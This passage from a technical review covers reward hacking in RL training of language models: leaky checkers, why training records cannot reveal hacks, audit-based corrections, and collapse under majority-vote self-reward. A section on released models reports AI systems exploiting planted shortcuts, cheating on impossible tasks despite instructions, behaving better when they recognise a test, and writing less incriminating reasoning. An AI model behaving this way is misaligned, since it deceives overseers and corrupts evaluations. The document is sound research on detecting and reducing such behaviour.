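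Loophole answers take over here only because the checker rejects a tenth of the correct answers. If it accepted them all, correct and loophole answers would keep their original ratio of 50 to 1, and accuracy would approach 98%.

### Hacks that earn no extra reward

In a real language model, hacks can spread even without that advantage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as any wrong response that the checker accepts, whether or not it looks like cheating. The paper assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer, so correct answers and hacks receive the same reward. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and let h be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. True accuracy is then a(1 − h).

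A growing hacked share doesn't always lower accuracy. If acceptance rises from 70% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 25%, accuracy goes up from 56% to 60%. If the hacked share reaches 35% instead, accuracy falls to 52%. In general, accuracy is falling whenever

a · dh/dt > (1 − h) · da/dt.

The left side is the accuracy lost as hacks displace correct answers, and the right side is the accuracy gained from higher acceptance.

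To work out when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, which means exact ascent on expected reward in infinitely small steps. Write v_C, v_H and v_R for the average directions in parameter space that make correct, hacked and rejected responses more probable. The log-odds that an accepted response is a hack change at the rate

d/dt log(h / (1 − h)) = a(1 − a) [ (v_H − v_C)·(v_C − v_R) + h ‖v_H − v_C‖² ].

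The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The second term in the bracket is the hack bias. It is never negative, and it arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The first term is the leakage from correctness to hacking. It is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Suppose that rejected answers tend to be long, correct ones shorter and hacks shorter still. A step towards shorter answers then boosts correct answers, but it boosts hacks even more. If hacks were longer than correct answers, leakage would be negative and could outweigh the hack bias.

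Hack bias creates a feedback loop. As hacks become a larger share of what the checker accepts, they contribute more to the next update, which tends to raise their share again. The loop can weaken or stop because the three directions change as the policy changes. For the same reason, Moya and colleagues' condition applies only to the current moment of training.

They first tested the condition on a toy problem with eight prompts and a four-parameter policy, small enough to compute every probability exactly. The checker initially accepted two-thirds of responses. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4h, so by the formula the hacked share should initially grow only if it starts above 25%. When the share started at 10%, reward and accuracy both rose throughout. At 30%, accuracy rose and later fell. At 50%, accuracy fell throughout. In another test, they fixed the starting share at 30% and changed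 only the rejected responses. Accuracy declined sooner when the initial leakage was +1, and didn't decline over the range they plotted when it was −3. Two runs with the same starting reward and number of hacks can therefore end very differently because of their rejected responses.

Moya and colleagues next used GRPO to train Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a table for replacing digits with pairs of digits, followed by six digits to convert, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The checker checked only the last two. The prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits but an error somewhere in the first ten, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of correct, copied and rejected answers so that it would produce all three.

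Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern was the same for all five random seeds. With a different starting mixture of examples, accuracy fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

This is a correctness collapse, but the optimisation kept working. The checker rejects any answer in the wrong format, so with 99.4% acceptance the model must have written well-formed answers almost every time. Signal loss then makes recovery unlikely, because if every prompt had that acceptance rate, about 95% of groups of eight would contain only accepted answers.

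Wang and colleagues write in their survey that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total task collapse. Moya and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because they designed their task to expose the problem. Copying is much easier than converting the digits, the model had already been trained on it, and hacks made up 56% of accepted answers at the start. Their result shows that a stable run can destroy accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

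### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Results are less dramatic with programming tests in common use. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two ways of rewarding the same model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One group of runs used the original tests for its reward, which number about three per task and accept some wrong programs. The other used only the tests added by a later project, MBPP+, which generated about 105 more per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang registered the main hypotheses in advance and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder using GRPO without a KL penalty for 400 steps, with five seeds per group.

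On new tasks scored with the added tests, the runs with stricter rewards finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Both groups improved on the starting model, so there was no collapse in correctness and no sign of an optimisation breakdown. Yet the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the added tests, and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. Others failed only because of quirks in the test suites.

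The share of falsely rewarded programs reached its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow, even when training continued to twice the length. It did not grow in two other small models either, staying flat in one and declining in the other. Zhang also found that the models wrote the same wrong outputs before training. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to make them more often.

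Moya and colleagues' formula may explain this. If hacks and correct answers push the parameters in the same direction, v_H equals v_C, both terms in the bracket are zero and the hacked share does not change. Most of the rewarded errors in Zhang's study look like honest attempts at the task. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was probably no single behaviour for training to strengthen. Listing labels or copying a hint, by contrast, is a single behaviour that earns reward on every prompt.

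Larger models may behave differently, because they may detect regularities in a test suite that a model with 1.5 billion parameters does not. Zhang's claims cover only models of this size and runs of this length. Larger models would also have plenty of opportunity to exploit loopholes. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections of software-engineering tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

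### Why the training record cannot expose the hacks

Reward curves looked healthy in all of these experiments, whatever happened to accuracy. Moya and colleagues prove that choosing better curves would not fix this problem. They consider a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient, and ask whether a monitor could use it to detect hacks.

The same checker could exist in two possible worlds, one where every answer it accepts is right and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the checker's decisions, so runs that start from the same model and use the same random choices produce identical records in both worlds. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

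Knowing that hacks exist does not help either. However the accepted answers are divided into right and wrong, swapping the two labels throughout leaves the record unchanged, so any verdict the monitor gives on a particular answer is wrong under one of the two labellings. No automatic correction that uses only the record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers, because an update that removes hacks under one labelling removes correct answers under the other.

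A KL penalty is a correction of this kind. Under gradient flow from the reference model, the KL divergence cannot exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by β, and the probability of a hack cannot change by more than the square root of half the divergence. With β = 1 and a 30-percentage-point rise in acceptance, the probability of a hack can rise or fall by at most 39 percentage points. The penalty can slow the spread of hacks, but it cannot favour correct answers over them.

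These proofs assume that the monitor has no information about the task beyond what the checker accepts. Engineers usually know more. Helff and colleagues' renaming test works because they know that a general rule should not depend on the names of the trains, and a person who read a few of the answers would notice the lists at once. Looking for hacks is therefore still worthwhile, but engineers cannot rule them out from reward, entropy and KL curves alone.

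### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, each of which shows whether an accepted answer is really correct. The simplest correction subtracts from every update the direction that would make the audited hacks more likely. Because hacks and correct answers depend on the same model parameters, this can also suppress some correct answers.

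Their main method, projected audit correction, first removes that direction's component along the reward gradient, so the correction doesn't change the momentary rate at which acceptance grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

If the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction keeps a minimum effectiveness κ, the hacked share after time t satisfies

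h(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) h(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the correction and D is an upper limit on the reward's pressure towards hacks. The influence of the starting share fades, leaving a ceiling of D / 4λκ. Doubling λ halves that ceiling if the other quantities stay the same.

In the digit task, Moya and colleagues also ran GRPO with each correction added, starting from the same model as the runs with GRPO alone. They audited either all accepted answers or a random quarter of them.

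| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The projection made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but runs with it got there sooner. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. In four of the five runs without it, acceptance was below its starting level after five rounds but later recovered.

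Full auditing used about 293 labels for the 320 responses in a run, which is nearly the same as having a correct checker. Runs with a quarter of the audits needed only 72 labels on average and kept about 97% of the improvement. Random selection gives every accepted answer a chance of inspection. If auditors always skipped some kind of answer, or shared the checker's blind spot, the guarantee would not cover the hacks they missed. Rare audits make each correction noisier, and a longer task with many different hacks might need far more audits.

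Developers can do some auditing before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the added ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false reward each task later gave. A developer could use it to repair or drop the tasks with the highest counts, though in Zhang's runs repairs would have improved the model's ability only a little.

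### Cheating rates in released models

Developers of the largest models rarely publish training curves, but they sometimes include tests for cheating in their system cards, the safety reports released with a model. These tests examine the finished model, so they provide no evidence about whether its training was stable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on very difficult or impossible computer-security problems. The testers planted an unauthorised shortcut in the surrounding software that let a model obtain a result without solving the problem. With maximum reasoning effort and no production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training but had not built training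 tasks to match this test. It cautions that a rate of zero on two planted shortcuts is limited evidence about other settings. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Anthropic's tests include coding problems with no legitimate solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

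Percentages like these are not comparable between companies, and they come from tasks chosen to provoke cheating. An impossible problem also has no correct answer, so a hack does not take the place of a correct solution. A model can therefore cheat often on impossible problems and still be highly accurate on solvable ones. Similarly, the shortcuts in the train puzzles were concentrated where the models could not find the rule.

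Low cheating rates also need careful interpretation, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study that took a couple of days, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of planted temptations, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, adding a sentence that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. At first, peralice mistook the cases flagged by the automatic grader for false alarms, because the model's explanations of its solutions sounded honest, but then found that the numbers in those explanations did not match the numbers in the code.

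## Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer

The checkers discussed so far are separate from the policy. Developers who have questions but no answer key sometimes let the policy supply its own reward, usually by majority vote. The training software samples several responses to each question and treats the most common final answer as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. An early version, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), trains a model on the same questions it is later tested on. Other researchers apply the vote to ordinary training sets.

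Suppose the correct answer is 15, and eight responses give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. A majority vote passes only the responses that say 12. Under GRPO, each of those gets an advantage of +0.77, and the other three, including both correct ones, get −1.29. Youden's index J is the pass rate of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. Here it is −0.83, because neither correct response passes and five of the six wrong ones do. The vote is therefore harmful on this question, but it is a perfect checker, with a J of 1, on any question where the majority is right.

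Majority voting rewards whichever answer the policy currently gives most often, so each update can change which answers are rewarded, whereas a fixed answer key stays the same throughout training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that this objective rewards consistency whether or not the answers are correct, so a policy that gives an identical response to every prompt earns the maximum reward.

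The vote is still useful at the start, because a majority is often more accurate than a single response. On a yes-or-no question that the policy gets right 60% of the time, a majority of 31 responses is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 13% and 2%. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish more generally between votes that fail because a small sample happens to miss the policy's most likely answer and votes that fail because that answer is wrong. More votes reduce only the first kind of failure. Without outside information, there is generally no way to tell whether a confident majority is right.

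### From doubled accuracy to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, using RLOO with 32 responses per prompt. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. They tested the model on recent problems from AIME and AMC, two American school competitions.

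Training on majority votes worked about as well as training on true answers when the data was 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 older AIME problems. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy with voting at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked at about double the starting level after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in a collapse.

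As accuracy on DAPO fell, the self-awarded reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every prompt, along with bits of unrelated text. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8), it wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1.

This is a correctness collapse caused by reward hacking. The optimiser was succeeding at its task, since the reward was close to its maximum, so the jump in KL divergence was not a sign of an optimisation breakdown. A monitor for entropy collapse would have missed the problem because the text around the final answers had become almost random, which kept the average entropy per token high even though the answers themselves had lost all variety. Signal loss then made the state hard to leave, because only the KL penalty still pulled the policy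 back. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a gain of 0.5 in average reward would outweigh a divergence of up to 500 per response.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems, rewarding agreement with its own majority answer. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output. Among the models they tried, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved and kept their gains.

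Wang and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy while they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The majority answer was almost always wrong, but the share of responses that gave it rose towards 1, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was larger when they trained the same model by majority vote on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, although they do not list that run among their collapses.

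### Other measures of confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, asked whether better settings or a different kind of self-reward would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO using GRPO and compared majority voting with four rewards based on the policy's token probabilities.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
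|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the group's most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |

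The formulas explain the last two kinds of failure. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003, so a policy that maximises the product of token probabilities learns to write less. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this advantage for short responses but rewards padding with predictable tokens. The 100-token response has an average log-probability of −0.105, and adding 100 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, raises the average to −0.053.

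Training with majority voting or self-certainty as the reward was more stable, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data (about 270 steps). The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward short or repetitive text. Training on majority votes still lowered entropy faster than training on true answers did.

He and colleagues then varied four settings. The number of responses per question mattered a great deal for majority voting. Training collapsed within 180 steps with groups of 32 and within 220 with groups of 16, but it did not collapse during the pass with groups of eight or fewer. The number of updates per batch mattered even more. Training was most stable with one update per batch of 64 prompts. With 64 small updates per batch, the policy collapsed within 20 steps, because the later updates relied on responses and votes from an outdated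 policy.

The other two settings were the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the KL penalty. Low temperatures made the votes unstable, and a high temperature delayed the decline but reduced the peak. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

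More votes bring collapse sooner because the more common answer wins more consistently. If 60% of responses to a question give one answer and 40% give another, the less common answer wins the majority vote in 29% of groups of seven, and the updates from those groups partly undo the others. It wins in only 13% of groups of 31. By Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of a GRPO update, the average update towards the more common answer is about twice as large in groups of 31 as in groups of seven. This helps if that answer is right. In Wang and colleagues' test-time experiments, a mathematics model trained on AMC problems had steadier accuracy with 64 votes than with 16.

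He and colleagues conclude that self-derived rewards all eventually collapse and differ only in when. Some of their runs fit this less well. Training with self-certainty neither collapsed nor produced much improvement at any group size they tried. A Qwen model already trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 also remained stable throughout its run with majority voting. These runs may have been too short to show collapse, since Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty collapsed under prolonged training in every setting they tested.

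### How the majority's share grows

Let m be the share of responses that give the majority answer. Suppose that in each round the optimiser finds the policy with the highest reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy. As in the earlier loophole example, this weights every response by exp(reward/β). Majority responses have a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the odds of the majority answer grow by a constant factor:

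m′ / (1 − m′) = e^(1/β) × m / (1 − m).

With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula does not include correctness, so if the correct answer starts just behind at 0.35, its share falls to 0.04 after the same three rounds.

This growth depends on measuring the KL divergence from the latest policy in each round. If the penalty always uses the original model as its reference, the same majority produces the same optimum every time, and the share stops at 0.64. With a β as small as 0.005, however, the factor is e^200, so the share comes extremely close to 1 even with a fixed reference.

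In real training, each round usually takes one gradient step towards the optimum instead of reaching it. He and colleagues present a theorem that the majority answer's share still converges geometrically to 1, meaning its distance from 1 shrinks by a constant factor e^(−1/β) per round. As stated in the main text, the theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. These assumptions are too weak to guarantee convergence to 1, because a share that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each gain half the previous one, rises forever but never passes 0.60.

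The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption, which is that every step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the exact optimum. If d = 1 − m is the distance from full agreement, a = e^(1/β), and a step covers a fraction f, then

d′ = d × [1 − f(a − 1)m / (1 + (a − 1)m)].

The appendix uses the bracket's value at m = 1 as an upper limit, but the bracket is larger at every lower share, so the printed inequality is wrong. With β = 1 and exact steps, the inequality implies that d falls from 0.60 to at most 0.22 in the first round, but d actually falls to 0.36.

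The proof can be repaired by using the fact that m never drops below its starting value. The bracket therefore never exceeds its own starting value, which is less than 1 if f has a positive minimum. This gives geometric convergence, but at a slower guaranteed rate. The rate e^(−1/β) applies only when every step reaches the exact optimum, and then only as m approaches 1.

Ordinary gradient steps may not meet the repaired condition either. When the majority is stable, the vote acts as a perfect checker for the majority answer, so the gap between that answer's share and 1 eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² after t updates, as in Rad and colleagues' model. The share still approaches 1, but not geometrically, because each update closes a smaller fraction of the remaining gap. Modern optimisers rescale their gradients, so a real run can converge faster than this simple model.

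He and colleagues' measurements support the claim that training converges on the initial majority answer. They trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step to make the votes reliable. The majority answers started at 7% to 15% of responses and reached 98.5% to 99.8% within 50 steps, and each remained the most common answer throughout.

They also trained on each of 25 problems separately, this time rewarding the average log-probability of the response instead of a vote. To see what the model favoured, they checked its greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Only two of the 25 greedy answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct while the greedy answer was still wrong. On the other 22 problems, training only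 made the model more confident in what it already favoured.

### Why accuracy falls after it has risen

Growing agreement on each question does not explain the late collapse. If every question keeps its first majority answer, accuracy settles at the share of questions on which that majority was right. Suppose 60% of responses to each question are correct in one half of the question set. In the other half, 20% are correct and one particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Accuracy starts at 40%, rises to 50% and stays there.

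A policy that answers 1 to everything no longer gives its initial majority answer to most questions, so the theorem's assumption of a stable majority must have failed. It probably failed because all questions share the same model parameters. An update that makes 1 more probable on a question where it is the majority answer can also make it more probable on other questions. It then becomes the majority answer on more of them, and further updates reinforce it. Moya and colleagues' hack bias works in a similar way, but here the answer treated as correct also changes.

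Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a constant supply of new problems pushes the policy towards a simple strategy of this kind, whereas a small set lets it settle on a separate answer to each problem and then stop learning. They also think hard problems speed up the collapse, because agreeing on an answer is easier than solving them.

Their comparison with frozen labels fits this explanation. They took majority votes from the starting model once, stored the winning answers and trained against them. Some of these labels are wrong, but they don't change with the policy, so answering 1 to everything no longer earns full reward. Training was much more stable than with labels updated during training, and accuracy was comparable. This is the best evidence that updating the labels contributes to the collapse, and it suggests that updating them may bring little benefit.

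However, frozen labels do not prevent every failure. In one experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the majority answers and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. Agreement with the fixed answers reached 100%, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks dropped to zero. They present this as confirmation that the optimum in their theory is reachable, but the theory concerns the prompts used in training and does not predict a total loss of ability on others. The extreme reuse of old responses is a more likely cause, since Shafayat and colleagues' frozen-label runs, which kept sampling new responses, did not collapse.

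### Which models last longer

How long self-rewarded training lasts before collapse depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. The larger Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because larger models fit wrong majority answers more quickly.

He and colleagues turned these differences into a measurement called the Model Collapse Step. They train a model by majority vote and track reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the vote gives the same reward as the true answer would. The Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. A wrong answer that differs from the majority answer still gets the correct reward of 0, so reward accuracy can fall that low only when nearly every response agrees on a wrong answer. The measurement therefore marks the end of a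 collapse and can't give early warning of one.

Training a model on its own majority answers until it collapses can help predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. He and colleagues tested this on seven models from three families, using settings that hasten collapse, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer generally gained more on AIME 2024 from a full pass of training with true answers. The collapse runs predicted these gains better than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. They also used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

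With only seven models, differences between the families could account for much of the pattern. He and colleagues describe the method as requiring no correct answers, which is true of the training, but calculating reward accuracy as they define it requires the correct answer to every question.

Rahman and colleagues showed that a model's earlier training can affect whether it improves when rewarded for matching its majority answer. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from this reward. The base version did improve with it, once they had trained the model to imitate written-out solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, all with correct final answers. Training on only the final solutions, without the reasoning, did not have this effect. The gains were larger when they also trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. This preparation still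 requires correct answers, but it uses them before the reinforcement learning begins.

### Stopping early and checking the votes

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers, and used them to choose when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the chosen model was close to its best on all of them. A developer needs some correct answers for this method, but far fewer than for ordinary training. Stopping early preserves the gains already made, but it doesn't allow the model to improve further.

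Models trained for longer without collapsing when the problems were easier. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO, judging difficulty either by the starting model's true accuracy or by how often its responses agreed with each other, which requires no answer key. With either selection, training did not collapse within three passes, and accuracy reached about the same level as training on all of DAPO with true answers. But the self-awarded reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little signal for either learning or hacking, and the researchers caution that longer training could still end in collapse.

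Co-Reward, a method from 2025, adds a second vote over responses to a rephrased version of the question. This should help when a wrong answer depends on the wording, but it cannot stop a policy from answering 1 to every question, because 1 would win both votes.

Wang and colleagues' experiments give little support for rephrasing. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, Co-Reward, which uses rephrased questions, beat plain majority voting in two, tied in five and did worse in 23. Both methods collapsed three times, while RENT, which rewards confidence in the form of low entropy, collapsed 11 times. Wang and colleagues ran these methods as baselines for their own, so they may not have found the best settings for each.

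Their own method updates more cautiously on questions where the majority is weak and replays answers on which the policy was previously unanimous. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 combinations and collapsed in two, both on AIME 2025 with models that started below 1% accuracy. The cautious updates don't protect against a wrong majority once it becomes strong.

Tools can add information that the vote lacks. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate each response's calculations into a short Python program and run it. A response gets extra votes if the program's result matches its answer. Suppose six responses give a wrong answer and four give the right one, and the check confirms only three of the right ones. If a confirmed response counts as three votes, the right answer wins by ten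 votes to six.

With this change, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% under plain voting and 7.7% before training. The gains on easier benchmarks were only 2.0 points on AMC and 1.6 on MATH-500, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations. The larger gain on AIME makes sense because wrong majorities are more common on hard problems. Higher final accuracy does not show that tool checks would prevent collapse in a much longer run. The check will also confirm a wrong answer if the program reproduces a misreading of the question.

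He and colleagues tried a version in which the policy judged its own answers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote an expression and then checked it against a list of rules. Around step 200 its judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and true performance kept rising.

The result depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two versions of the checking prompt, while the instruction-tuned model learned with both and improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. He et al. class this as an external reward, although the judge is still the policy and can change as it trains. Its advantage over a majority vote is that the judge checks whether each expression follows the rules and reaches the target, so a wrong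 answer isn't rewarded for being common.

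## Why training on wrong majority answers often works

Training on majority votes often recovers most of the gain from training on true answers, even when many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) puts the recovered share at 55% to 100% in four of Shafayat and colleagues' runs. This is puzzling if each question's label affects only the policy's answers to that question. The majority answer is the one the policy already gives most often, so where it is wrong, the policy should keep getting the question wrong.

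Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the model's most common answer across 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, nearly three times as many as resampling alone would correct. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from training on others.

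### The batch outweighs the prompt

Each update sums the gradients from a batch of prompts and applies the result to parameters that all prompts share. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a prompt's output comes from its own gradient. The share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models in batches of 64 to 128 prompts, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in batches of 64. A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own prompt.

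In the first training batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. To a first approximation, the update from majority votes still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues compared gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Each prompt's own mislabelled gradient added 0.007 to the cosine between the update and the direction that would have raised the true reward on that prompt. The other prompts' gradients added 0.075, almost exactly what they add under true labels.

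Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response so that they could compare the two kinds of label fairly. On the first update after sampling, a GRPO step is the sum of these gradients, each multiplied by the response's advantage. Changing the labels changes only the advantages, so the researchers could compute both updates from the same responses.

Two updates from different prompts would not align perfectly even if all the labels were true. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves and used the agreement between two true-label updates as the benchmark. If X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the true update on the other, Y the cosine between two true updates and Z the cosine between two vote updates, then

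corrected cosine = X / √(YZ)

estimates how well the two kinds of update would agree in an unlimited batch.

| Model | True against true (Y) | Vote against true (X) | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

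Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The 95% intervals for the Llama models start at 0.92 and 0.94, so a deviation of about 20 degrees could have gone undetected in those models.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into a part along the true update and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − b) G_true + E.

The shrinkage, b, is the share of the true update that is lost under voting. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_true. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes the direction of the update. The cosine between the true update and the voting update is (1 − b) / √((1 − b)² + R²).

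In the Qwen3-4B-Base run, b was −0.055 and R was 0.43 at the start, giving a cosine of 0.93. By step 20, b was 0.02 and R was 0.24, so the vote update delivered 98% of the true update and pointed 14 degrees away from it. These figures exclude prompts where every response had the same true reward, because the true update is zero there. Votes can still produce a gradient on those prompts, and including them raised the initial R to 0.75. The corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), so the extra gradients mostly add noise.

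Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how the errors add up. For B vectors of typical length s, with an average cosine of ρ between pairs,

|sum|² = B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ].

If the vectors point in unrelated directions, ρ is zero and the sum has length s√B. If they share a direction, the sum grows in proportion to B once B is well above 1/ρ. For Qwen3-4B-Base, true gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 on prompts where it was wrong. The cosines between label errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002 for the same two groups, about what a random reward gives. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the true signal dominates beyond roughly 37 to 50 prompts, and they trained with 256.

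Let w be the share of prompts with a wrong majority. Write s_e and ρ_e for the typical length and average cosine of the errors, and s_g and ρ_g for those of the true gradients. Then

R² = w (s_e/s_g)² × [1 + (wB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Suppose half the majority answers are wrong, the errors are as long as the true gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated to one another, R is 0.29 with 256 prompts and 0.10 with 2,560. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the true gradients are, R is 0.54 with 256 prompts and never falls below 0.5, however large the batch. In general, as the batch grows, R approaches w(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

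The model may also learn something useful from wrong majority labels. On prompts with a wrong majority, the vote gradients had an average cosine of 0.0093 with one another, slightly higher than the true gradients did, so these labels also push the model in a common direction. Part of what it learns is probably formatting. Both rewards gave zero to a response without a readable final answer, and a third of the responses lacked one at the first step. Formatting cannot be the whole explanation, because majority accuracy, which ignores unreadable responses, also improved.

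### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

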